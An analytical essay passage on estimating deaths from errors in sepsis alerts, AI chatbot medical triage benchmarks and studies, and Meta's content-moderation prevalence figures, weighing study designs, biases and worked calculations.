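Even an early alert does nothing if staff have stopped responding to alerts because too many are false. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes the 13% acknowledgement rate mentioned earlier to this *alert fatigue*, workload and the model's errors.

Accuracy per patient can hide the burden on staff, because the software calculates a new score every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), the new Epic model ran silently through 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. When evaluated once per patient, it had an AUROC of 0.86 and produced six false alarms for every correct alert. When its repeated predictions during each stay were judged on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, its AUROC was 0.62 and it produced 24 false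 alarms for every correct alert.

The gap arises partly because the usual method picks each patient's score with hindsight. For patients with sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began and discards any earlier false alarm, but a nurse on the ward doesn't know which eight hours those will be. Tuttle and colleagues tested the standard version of the model, without the local tuning that Wong and colleagues' hospitals had done. With tuning, the AUROC for repeated scores was 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours.

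Hospitals often deal with false alarms by muting further alerts about the same patient for several hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think that patients who later developed sepsis often set off an early false alarm, which then muted the alert they needed. Muting can therefore cause misses that would not show up in a test of the model alone.

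COMPOSER is a sepsis alert used in two emergency departments in California. Patients got antibiotics sooner only when a nurse acknowledged the alert and planned to tell a doctor immediately, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools tested in live use. Four in five COMPOSER alerts were false, but each nurse received fewer than two a month.

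### Prompt confirmation and coin flips

Most research on sepsis alerts measures only their accuracy. Of the 11 studies of emergency-department alerts in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three measured what happened to care or to patients. The most influential of the three tested TREWS, a machine-learning alert from Johns Hopkins that monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The researchers analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the alert had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were 18.7% less likely to die than the rest, a difference of 3.3 percentage points.

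Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so it measures the effect of a prompt response, not of having the system. Response times were also not randomized. Clinicians may confirm an alert quickly when the signs are clear or the ward is quiet, and slowly when a patient is frail or has several illnesses. Taj and colleagues judged the study to be at serious risk of bias for this reason.

The effect also seems too large to be explained by faster antibiotics alone. If each hour's delay raises the odds of death by 4%, an 18.7% reduction would require patients in the prompt group to have received antibiotics about six hours earlier. An hour may matter more for the sickest patients, and a prompt response can bring other help, such as fluids or closer monitoring. Still, some of the difference probably existed before anyone saw the alert.

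Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, tested this suspicion with an imaginary alert that could not work. They placed it at a random moment in each of more than 650,000 emergency visits. A patient who already had a lactate result above a low cut-off by then had a 60% chance of joining the "prompt" group. Everyone else joined the "late" group.

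In one health system, 3.3% of the prompt group died, compared with 6.4% of the late group. In the other, the figures were 3.6% and 5.1%. The differences remained after adjustment for age, existing illnesses and severity, even though no clinician had seen an alert. A lactate result showed that doctors were already investigating the patient, and the differences disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether one was available.

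Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded a startup, and Shashikumar worked on COMPOSER, a rival to TREWS, but readers can judge their argument without trusting them. A better objection is that they used lactate directly to form the groups, which probably linked the two more closely than TREWS did, so their random alerts may exaggerate the bias. TREWS may well have saved lives, but we cannot establish that, or how many, with a method that finds a large benefit from random alerts.

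The critics also noticed that patients with sepsis whom TREWS had not flagged had a lower unadjusted death rate than those whose alerts staff confirmed promptly. The missed patients were probably less ill. Because the severity of illness also affects who dies, a count of deaths among missed patients doesn't show how many the misses caused.

### Deaths that a model expected

Other studies, like the study of NHS Trusts described earlier, compare actual deaths with a forecast. With COMPOSER, the death rate from sepsis was 1.9 percentage points (17%) below the forecast, with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 3.5 points. The forecast allowed for the season, existing trends and how ill the patients were, but not for other changes in care.

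The May 2026 preprint *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* reports an even larger effect for Epic's model. After one health system made the alerts visible in August 2024, 1.21% of inpatients died. A model trained on earlier patients had predicted 1.82%. Across 14,254 hospital stays, the difference would be about 87 lives saved in four months.

That number is probably much too high. It would mean that the alert prevented a third of all deaths in the hospital. Kamran and colleagues note that sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, so the alert would have had to prevent almost every death in which sepsis played a part. The clinicians in Rhee's study thought that only 12% of sepsis deaths were potentially preventable.

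The patients may also have changed. The study includes about 195 hospital stays a day before the alert went live and 111 a day afterwards, and a smaller share of the later patients had sepsis. An alert can help doctors treat sepsis, but it should not make sepsis much rarer. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted (43.5% instead of 47.0%), which could be because the alert reduced needless prescriptions or because the later patients were healthier.

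### Trials that assigned the alert at random

Random assignment removes the largest of these biases, though most of the trials have been small. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (2025) pooled seven of them, with a total of 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with an alert (odds ratio 0.84), but the margin of error ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. Patients in the alert groups received antibiotics only about five minutes sooner on average. Getting antibiotics that much earlier is far too small a change to explain a 16% reduction, so either the alerts helped in some other way or the reduction was due to chance.

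Some alerts speed up treatment more than that. In a US trial of 598 emergency patients, hospital staff gave antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 when the software notified both the doctor and a pharmacist. Patients in that group also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. In a Thai trial, the typical wait was 46 minutes, only 4 minutes shorter than with an older alert based on fixed rules. Because that trial compared two alerts, its small difference does not show that having no alert would be harmless.

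SCREEN, the Saudi trial that switched wards from hidden to visible alerts in random order, was much larger than any of these. Its analysis covered 60,055 admissions and 43 of the 45 wards. The alert used simple rules, not machine learning. According to Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts (margin of error 7% to 23%).

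The *number needed to screen* was 206, meaning one death was averted for every 206 patients admitted to a ward with visible alerts. For the 29,442 patients on those wards, that is about 143 deaths averted, with a plausible range of 69 to 210. Masking the alerts for the same patients would have led to that many more deaths.

Yet the raw death rates were almost identical. On wards with visible alerts, 937 patients (3.2%) died, compared with 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) on wards with masked alerts. At the masked wards' rate, 13 fewer patients would have died on the wards with visible alerts. The trial's result is therefore 143 lives saved if the analysis adjusts for differences between the two groups, or 13 lost if it doesn't.

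### How equal death rates can hide a benefit

The two groups differed mainly in when patients arrived. *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, a physician's critique of the trial in Sensible Medicine, points out that most patients with masked alerts came in 2019 and early 2020, while most with visible alerts came in late 2020 and 2021. This timing can hide a benefit. In the following invented figures, the alert cuts deaths by a fifth both before and during a pandemic, but most patients with visible alerts arrive during it.

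| | Masked alerts | Visible alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 220 of 8,000 die (2.75%) | 44 of 2,000 die (2.2%) |
| During the pandemic | 80 of 2,000 die (4.0%) | 256 of 8,000 die (3.2%) |
| Total | 300 of 10,000 die (3.0%) | 300 of 10,000 die (3.0%) |

The alert saved 75 lives. If the patients in the right-hand column had died at the masked rate for their own period, 375 of them would have died instead of 300. Because of the pandemic, the totals show no effect from the alert.

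The groups in SCREEN also differed on admission. Of the patients with visible alerts, 11.8% had covid-19, compared with 5.2% of the others, and a larger share had weakened immune systems. The adjusted figure is therefore the right one to use, as a reader commenting on Sensible Medicine argued. Using the raw figure also requires an assumption, because it treats the two groups as comparable despite these known differences.

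However, the adjusted figure depends on the statistical model behind it. The estimate of 143 deaths averted implies that about 3.7% of patients on the visible wards would have died without the alerts, a rate nobody observed. In the first and last periods, every ward had the same setting, so there was no other group to compare patients with. The pandemic also affected some wards far more than others. The hospitals turned some into covid wards and others into intensive care units, and the researchers expected the covid wards to fall disproportionately in the visible group. They planned to adjust for this, but labelling a ward as covid or intensive care cannot capture everything that changed there.

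Only 14.6% of patients on the visible wards set off an alert, compared with 17.6% on the masked wards. This fits poorly with the idea that patients on the visible wards were at higher risk. Nurses may have recorded vital signs differently once abnormal readings caused a pop-up, or the alert may have been poor at detecting patients who were ill with covid.

Other evidence supports a real effect. Among patients who set off an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when it was visible and 6.8% when it was masked. Staff also tested lactate more often when alerts were visible. About 12% of the masked alerts reached staff, perhaps because patients moved between wards, which would make the measured benefit smaller than the true one. The alerts probably prevented some deaths, but the figure of 143 is an estimate from a model.

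The trial also counted only deaths in hospital, so anyone who went home within 90 days was recorded as a survivor, even if they died the following week. According to the critique in Sensible Medicine, treatment succeeds only if patients are still alive three months later, wherever they are. Some of the 143 may have died later at home.

### The harm that came with the alerts

Making the alerts visible changed more than the death rate. Critical Care Reviews lists several other results:

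| | Visible alerts | Masked alerts | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis | 4.5% | 3.6% | odds 20% higher |
| *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can trigger | 0.6% | 0.5% | odds 30% higher |
| Emergency call for a patient in collapse | 1.0% | 0.6% | odds 24% higher |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | risk 14% lower |
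| New bacteria resistant to several drugs | 1.8% | 2.0% | odds 12% lower |

The adjusted figures, converted into numbers of patients in the same way as the deaths, imply about 210 extra people on kidney replacement therapy and 43 extra *C. difficile* infections. Anyone who reports the 143 deaths averted should report these too, because all three figures come from the same wards and the same kind of adjustment.

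Some of the extra kidney treatment may reflect the alert's success, since patients who survive sepsis can go on to need dialysis. Even if all 143 patients saved had needed it, about 65 extra cases would remain, although both estimates are uncertain. Covid-19 can also damage the kidneys, and it was more common on the wards where alerts were visible. If the adjustment failed to remove that effect, it probably also failed to remove all the extra covid deaths, in which case the alerts saved more than 143 people.

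The infections are easier to link to the alerts. Among patients who set off an alert, 80.8% started new antibiotics during their ward stay when the alert was visible, compared with 72.2% when it was masked. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality*, a report on the trial, notes that changes in antibiotic use may have affected both infections and kidney treatment. It adds that emergency calls may have risen because staff who were watching for trouble called for help sooner, not because more hearts stopped.

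Someone who gives equal weight to serious harms caused and serious harms not prevented would probably still want the alerts, because death is worse than a treatable infection and the alerts save many lives. The case is less clear for someone who gives more weight to harms caused, especially if the true number of deaths prevented is closer to 69.

### Alerts for hearts and general decline

Results can be much simpler to interpret when the two groups are in hospital at the same time, as in a trial of a different AI alert. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested software in Taiwan that read the electrocardiograms (heart tracings) of 15,965 hospital patients and estimated their risk of dying. Researchers randomly chose which patients' doctors would receive the estimate, with a warning if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the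 alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the rest.

The risk of death fell by 17%, close to SCREEN's 15%, but here the reduction is visible in the raw death rates, with about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The margin of error ran from 1% to 30%, so the benefit could be very small. Most of the reduction was among patients with high-risk tracings, whose risk fell by 31%. Taj and colleagues treat this concentration as a limit on the evidence, but it is also what one would expect if the warnings worked, because only those patients had a warning.

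Nobody is sure how the warnings saved lives, though high-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care. A second Taiwanese trial, with 13,631 patients, used electrocardiograms to look for weak hearts. It raised new diagnoses from 1.1% to 1.5%, but deaths within 30 days did not change. A month may be too short for treatment of a weak heart to show a benefit. The researchers also changed the main outcome after registering the trial, so Taj and colleagues rated it at high risk of bias.

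Alerts for general deterioration have a similarly mixed record. Advance Alert Monitor, introduced in stages at 19 US hospitals, sends warnings to nurses in a remote centre, who check them before calling the ward. Patients who reached the alert level were 16% less likely to die within 30 days if their hospital had already started using it. However, hospitals did not join in random order, and those with better staffing or computer systems may have gone first. Two earlier randomised trials of deterioration alerts found no significant difference in patients' outcomes. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) shows that hospitals can test such software in randomised trials instead of relying on staged introductions.

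### Deaths per hundred missing alerts

The next table puts the studies of sepsis alerts on one rough scale. It rests on two assumptions: for the pooled trials, that 10% of sepsis patients die without alerts, and for SCREEN, that the alerts affected only the patients who set them off.

| Evidence | Comparison | Extra deaths per 100 patients without the alert or prompt response |
|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Late and prompt confirmation | 3.3 (1.7 to 5.1) |
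| COMPOSER | Forecast and actual deaths | 1.9 (0.3 to 3.5) |
| Seven pooled trials | Random assignment | 1.5 (−1.6 to 3.8) |
| SCREEN, adjusted | Masked and visible alerts | 2.8 (1.3 to 4.1) |
| SCREEN, raw | Masked and visible alerts | −0.2 (−1.7 to 1.1) |

A range of about one to three deaths per 100 fits most of this evidence, including the estimate of one from the New York figures. The figure could also be zero if SCREEN's adjustment is unreliable. The rows are not strictly comparable, because many patients with masked alerts in SCREEN did not have sepsis. If only half had sepsis, as the researchers assumed when they planned the trial, the adjusted figure would be five to six deaths per 100 patients with sepsis.

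A larger limitation is that these figures leave out the misses that accuracy studies count. SCREEN measured what happened when software detected a possible case but did not show the alert. It could not measure the harm to patients with sepsis whom the software never detected, because there was no alert to show. In the year before the trial, patients who would not have set off the alert accounted for just over half of all deaths on the wards. Some of them may have had sepsis that a better alert would have caught, but no trial has shown how many it would have saved.

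At two deaths per 100 misses, the ten misses in the earlier example would cause 0.2 deaths on average, not one. Counting only deaths, alerting at a 5% risk would then break even if one in 950 false alarms killed someone, rather than one in 190. SCREEN's figures imply about one extra *C. difficile* infection for every 100 patients with a visible alert. If a tenth of those infections were fatal, they alone would cause about one death per 1,000 alerts, which is close to the break-even rate.

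## Can triage errors be converted into deaths?

Sepsis alerts are for patients already in hospital, while triage decides who should go there and how soon. *Under-triage* means ranking a case as less urgent than it is, and *over-triage* means ranking it as more urgent. An under-triaged patient may stay at home with an illness that needs treatment today. If she dies there, perhaps no one will connect her death with the advice she got. Researchers therefore usually count triage errors on test cases, which doesn't establish how many deaths the errors would cause.

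Over-triage gets a patient seen early, but it can harm others by making them wait longer. Suppose six patients an hour arrive at an emergency department that can treat six an hour. If a chatbot sends two more people an hour who don't need to be there, ten extra patients are waiting after five hours, and the next arrival waits 100 minutes longer. Staff can still treat the sickest patients first, but someone whose sepsis is not yet obvious waits with everyone else.

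### Scoring omissions and harmful advice together

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a medical benchmark that rates harm from acting and harm from failing to act on one scale. It has 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. The researchers listed actions a doctor might take in each case, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249 options. Three doctors rated every option from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that doing it could. Ratings of 8 and 2 indicate moderate harm, 7 and 3 mild harm, and 4 to 6 an action of uncertain value.

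For a patient with a simple urinary infection, failing to recommend an antibiotic is an error of omission, while prescribing opioids for the pain or sending the patient to an emergency room is an error of commission. The raters considered only medical harm to that patient, so the test does not count the harm a needless emergency visit does to others in the queue.

The first version of the study, from December 2025, tested 31 language models and found that 76.6% of their severe errors were omissions. Each model made roughly 12 to 40 severe errors over the 100 cases, compared with 29 for an imaginary "No Intervention" system that never recommended anything. Following the worst models' advice would therefore have been more dangerous than doing nothing, while the best models made fewer than half as many severe errors.

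The 76.6% partly reflects how the researchers built the cases. The lists contained many important actions that could be left out, so even a policy that chose its recommendations at random made 63.9% of its severe errors by omission. That is about 1.8 omissions for each error of commission, compared with 3.3 for the models. The models leaned towards omission, but much less than the 76.6% suggests. The share of omissions is also a poor measure of safety, because it is 100% for a system that recommends nothing and zero for one that recommends everything, and both would be dangerous.

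Safety was highest at intermediate levels of restraint, as one would expect if very restrained models leave out necessary care and very unrestrained ones add harmful care. Making a restrained model more restrained can therefore make it less safe.

A revised version from July 2026 added 1,000 variations on the cases and focused on 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors. Doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model tested. The scoring of the do-nothing system must have changed as well, since 29 errors cannot be spread over 37 cases, so this result does not simply mean that the models improved.

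Doing nothing was also bound to score badly, because each case began with a doctor who wanted a specialist's help and the researchers looked for clinically significant cases. Most people who ask a chatbot about a sore throat would come to no harm without an answer. The scoring was strict too, often counting an action as omitted if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up.

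Gringras found the same tendency in cases chosen to set caution against helpfulness. Average harm from omission was higher than from commission in all six models, especially GPT-5.2 (1.13 versus 0.09). Neither test followed real patients. Wu and colleagues warn that their harm rates describe performance on the selected cases, not how often harm occurs in practice. They chose their weights for mild, moderate and severe errors (1, 8 and 24) to keep the ranking of models stable, so the weights cannot be used to convert minor injuries into an equivalent number of deaths.

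### Half of emergencies, or two conditions?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 written cases. They ran each case in 16 versions, changing the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced barriers to care, and whether the prompt included a statement that might sway the answer, such as someone playing down the symptoms. This gave 960 responses. Half came from cases with a single correct answer:

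| Correct advice | Responses | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | not possible | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 51.6% | not possible |

The 51.6% under-triage rate represents 33 of 64 responses, all about two conditions, though headlines reported it as a failure to recognise half of all emergencies. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin, in five of 32. In the asthma case, it often noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

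Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health told the patient to go to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across both sets, the under-triage rate was 17%. The rate for real emergencies depends on how many resemble the asthma case and how many resemble the stroke, so neither 17% nor 52% measures it. For twelve other scenarios, including appendicitis, the study accepted either of the two most urgent answers, so advice to wait a day counted as correct.

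A peer reviewer objected that the 960 responses made the test look larger than it was, since changing the patient's details mostly made little difference to the answers. That is a fair criticism of the emergency figure in particular, which is closer to a test of two conditions than of 64 patients. The over-triage figure also needs care, because it was 34% when the case included test results and vital signs and 95% when it did not. It also includes advice to see a doctor in the next few weeks, which would not add anyone to an emergency department's queue.

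OpenAI replied that people are meant to ask ChatGPT Health follow-up questions, that few users had access to it, and that the company was still improving it, according to Latest News Todays' *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study*. The test did forbid clarifying questions and required the chatbot to choose one of four letters. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that this could hide more nuanced advice. They still thought real users would probably get worse results, because users' descriptions are less complete than a doctor's.

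Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, checked how much the format mattered. They gave the original cases to six later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing the wording of the question and the form of the answer. The results for the four emergency cases (asthma and ketoacidosis, each with and without test results) were:

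| Question | Answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

Every under-triaged answer in patients' wording and free text was one level below the emergency department. The models typically told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to an emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high or symptoms got worse. The scoring put this advice in the same category as waiting 24 to 48 hours. A doctor who reviewed 23 free-text answers, including many difficult ones, considered 20 safe and did not agree that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department.

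In an earlier experiment, the format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department for an asthma patient in four of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer freely. The cases were different, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they show that the format can create apparent failures as well as hide them.

The retest does not rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, because it tested several companies' underlying models rather than the product itself. Asking for a different kind of answer can change the advice as well as the score. The models also often failed to send the asthma patient without test results to the emergency department, whatever the format. At most, the evidence shows that chatbots of early 2026 were unreliable on emergencies that were not yet obvious. The 52% figure depends too much on a few cases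 to use as a general miss rate.

A chatbot's reported confidence is little help in finding its mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used 112 written cases and recorded 23 under-triaged emergencies. The chatbots had reported high confidence in all 23.

### Advice that people don't follow

A wrong answer can cause a death only if it changes what someone does. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use either one of three language models or whatever sources they would normally use at home. Participants imagined having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios, then chose among five responses ranging from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

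When the models received the full scenarios directly, they chose the right response 56.3% of the time on average. People using the same models were right less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than people without the models, and were worse at naming a condition that could explain the symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the person's first message left out important information. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

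The models in this experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also not ill, so they felt none of the fear or pain that might send someone to hospital whatever a chatbot advised. But unlike the ChatGPT Health test, the experiment measured what people would have decided without the model. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the symptoms were. Many people whom a chatbot wrongly tells to wait may therefore have been planning to wait anyway.

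In an experiment in the July version of NOHARM, 101 general physicians wrote treatment plans for six cases each. They scored higher with access to GPT-5.4 than without AI, but they often left out the model's appropriate recommendations and still scored below leading models working alone. A count of the model's errors would miss these omissions, because the model had recommended what the doctors left out.

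### From 10,400 errors to between 2 and 104 deaths

These missing steps can be written as a multiplication:

deaths = consultations × share that are emergencies × under-triage rate × share of patients diverted × added risk of death from delay

A patient is "diverted" if she would otherwise have sought care in time and instead follows the advice to wait. Suppose people hold one million consultations with a chatbot and 2% of them concern emergencies. At the 52% under-triage rate, the chatbot wrongly tells 10,400 people to wait. If it diverts between 10% and 50% of them, and the delay adds between 0.2% and 2% to their risk of death, the results are:

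| Added risk of death | 10% diverted | 50% diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 deaths | 10 deaths |
| 2% | 21 deaths | 104 deaths |

All the inputs except the 52% are invented, so the same 10,400 errors could mean anywhere from two deaths to 104, and a better estimate of the under-triage rate would not settle which. Using the retest's 17% instead of 52% lowers the range to between one and 34 deaths. The highest added risk assumed here, one death per 100 errors, is similar to the earlier rough estimate of one to three deaths per 100 missing sepsis alerts, but the sepsis patients were already ill enough to be in hospital.

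The 2% figure for emergencies could easily be wrong too. A peer reviewer pointed out that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult ChatGPT Health. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the tool is available at all hours and does not turn urgent cases away. Both points can be true, and together they suggest that the emergencies people bring to chatbots are mostly ambiguous ones, which chatbots handle worst. The number of consultations is also uncertain. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure of about 40 million daily users, while *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* describes a rollout to a small group. Using a rate per million consultations avoids having to settle that number.

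Multiplying averages also assumes the inputs are unrelated, but people who feel very ill are probably the least willing to wait. Suppose half of the 10,400 have an added risk of 0.2% and half 2%. Suppose also that the chatbot diverts 50% of the first group but only 10% of the second. That gives about 16 deaths, while multiplying the averages (30% diverted and an added risk of 1.1%) would give 34.

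### Counting the people a chatbot sends to hospital

The calculation so far includes only the harm. The chatbot also correctly tells the other 9,600 people with emergencies to go to hospital, and some of them would otherwise have stayed at home. Suppose 60% of people with these emergencies would have sought care without the chatbot, half of all users follow advice that contradicts their own plan, and delay adds 1% to the risk of death.

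| | Told to wait | Told to go |
|---|---|---|
| People with emergencies | 10,400 | 9,600 |
| Had planned to do the opposite | 6,240 | 3,840 |
| Change their plan | 3,120 | 1,920 |
| Effect | 31 deaths caused | 19 deaths prevented |

The net result is 12 extra deaths. If only 40% would have sought care on their own, the chatbot would cause about 21 deaths and prevent 29, a net saving of eight lives with the same error rate. On these assumptions, the chatbot does harm overall only if it recognises a smaller share of emergencies than its users would have acted on without it. At 52% under-triage, this happens when more than 48% would have sought care on their own.

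People who hold the three views on how to count harm would use these figures differently. Someone who gives all deaths equal weight needs only the net 12. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it would give extra weight to the 31, because those people were going to get help until the chatbot talked them out of it. Someone who counts only what a comparison can show would have firmer evidence for the net 12 than for the 31 and the 19 separately.

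Over-triage could outweigh the net effect in either direction. Of the million consultations, 980,000 are not emergencies. If 5% of these led to a needless emergency department visit, there would be 49,000 extra visits. If crowding caused one death among other patients for every 5,000 extra visits, about ten people would die, nearly as many as the net 12. These numbers are guesses, and neither the ChatGPT Health test nor Bean's experiment followed the other patients in the queue. Bean and colleagues found no significant sign that their models led people to overestimate urgency, but they warned that needless requests could overwhelm health services as more people use chatbots.

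### What to measure first

The added risk from delay has the widest range of any input in the calculation, but the share of patients diverted is more important to measure. Doctors have some evidence on how dangerous it is to delay treatment for particular diseases, though it is often biased in the same ways as sepsis studies. There is much less evidence on how often a chatbot changes what a sick person does, which determines whether the chatbot causes or prevents deaths.

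Asking people what care they plan to seek before and after they see a chatbot's answer shows who changes course, and in which direction. A trial record on Syfrah describes a study that does this, with a target of 6,360 participants who use either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine. However, it uses written cases, and what people say they would do may differ from what they do when they are ill. Xi (2026), writing for the website 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that looked at both the intentions and the actual care of patients who used an AI symptom checker. The study reported more appropriate use of care.

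The best test would combine these designs. Researchers could randomly offer real users either the chatbot or their usual sources of information, record what each person planned to do, and then check medical records to see who had an emergency and how soon they were treated. They would not have to stop anyone from seeking care. With 50,000 people in each group and emergencies in 2% of cases, each group would include about 1,000 emergencies. Researchers could then compare the share of emergency patients in each group who reached care in time, with a margin of error of about four percentage points on the difference. In the example with 12 extra deaths, the chatbot lowers that share from 60% to 54%, a change the trial would have a good chance of detecting.

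Counting deaths directly would take a far larger trial. If 2% of people with emergencies die, there would be about 400 deaths among a million users. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 50 deaths between two groups of that size, enough to hide a net effect of 12. Researchers would do better to measure how many people the chatbot delays and how many it sends to hospital sooner, then estimate deaths separately for each disease.

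## How much harm follows when a platform leaves a threat alone?

When a chatbot wrongly tells a patient to wait, the patient will often appear later in a hospital's records. The harm from threats that a platform leaves online is harder to trace, because most of them lead to nothing, and when one does end in violence, the police may never find the post. Platforms therefore estimate how often people see content that breaks the rules, which is easier to measure.

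### Sampling what people see

A platform can take a random sample of views, each being one appearance of a post on someone's screen, and have people label what was shown. The share of views that show rule-breaking content is the *prevalence*. Facebook's first published figure for hate speech, in 2020, was 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views, as Culliford reported for Reuters. The sample includes posts that no user reported and no software flagged, so prevalence includes violations the platform missed, which a count of removals leaves out.

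Because violations are rare, the sample has to be large. To estimate a prevalence of 0.15% to within 0.005 percentage points, a platform would need to label about 2.3 million randomly chosen views. It could label fewer if it sampled suspicious posts more heavily, as in the hospital audit described earlier.

Prevalence measures exposure, so a post seen a million times counts a million times as much as a post seen once. That makes sense for a gory video, which harms the people who watch it, but much less sense for a threat. Suppose a platform has 100 million views in a day. A gory video gets 100,000 of them, and a man's threat to kill his former partner gets 20. Removing the video before anyone saw it would lower prevalence by 0.1 percentage points. Removing the threat would lower it by 0.00002 points, even if the man later carried it out.

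Removing a threat does little to stop the person who wrote it. Removal spares the target from reading the threat and keeps other people from joining in, but it may hide the warning from a friend who would have called the police. Leaving a post up therefore does different harm from telling nobody about its author, and prevalence measures only part of the harm from leaving it up.

### When Meta chose to remove less

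In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced changes meant to allow more speech and reduce wrongful removals. It stopped using software to search for less serious violations and waited for users to report them, but kept searching for the worst material, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. Meta had in effect raised its threshold for acting, for a huge number of people at once. The change is a natural experiment, meaning a change made for other reasons that researchers can use to study cause and effect.

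According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the company first halved its mistakes and then cut them by more than 75% in the United States. Social Media Today relayed figures showing that about 90% of its removals were correct by the third quarter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted each quarter. For 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million. Some users also lost whole accounts by mistake and often could appeal only to more AI, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026).

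A platform can make fewer mistaken removals without getting better at judging posts. If it goes from 100 removals with ten mistakes to 50 removals with five, it has halved its mistakes, but the share of its removals that are correct is still 90%. It has also left up 45 posts that it would previously have been right to remove.

Prevalence should show whether that happened. In Meta's *Integrity Reports Q3 2024*, from before the change, the company described prevalence as consistent. By the third quarter of 2025, it had risen for nudity and for violent and graphic content on both platforms, and for bullying on Facebook. The latest figures come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*:

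| Share of views | Late 2025 (Q4) | Spring 2026 (Q2) |
|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |

Violent and graphic content rose by about a third on Facebook and by half on Instagram. Meta attributes these increases to real-world events, and the fall in nudity to language models that caught posts its other systems had missed. Both columns date from after the January 2025 change, so the table cannot show its initial effect.

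Comparing Meta's recent prevalence figures with older ones is risky because the company has changed how it measures prevalence. It attributed the 2025 increases largely to new training and procedures for the people who label the samples, and has since said that AI tools will help with the measurement. If those tools miss some of the same threats as the software that removes posts, those threats will be counted as harmless, and prevalence will look lower than it is.

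The violent and graphic category is also a poor guide to threats, which Meta tracks separately as "violence and incitement". Meta said its figures for early 2026 were generally stable, and did not list violence and incitement among the exceptions. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports that a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Both could be right, because the group counted comments and Meta counts views.

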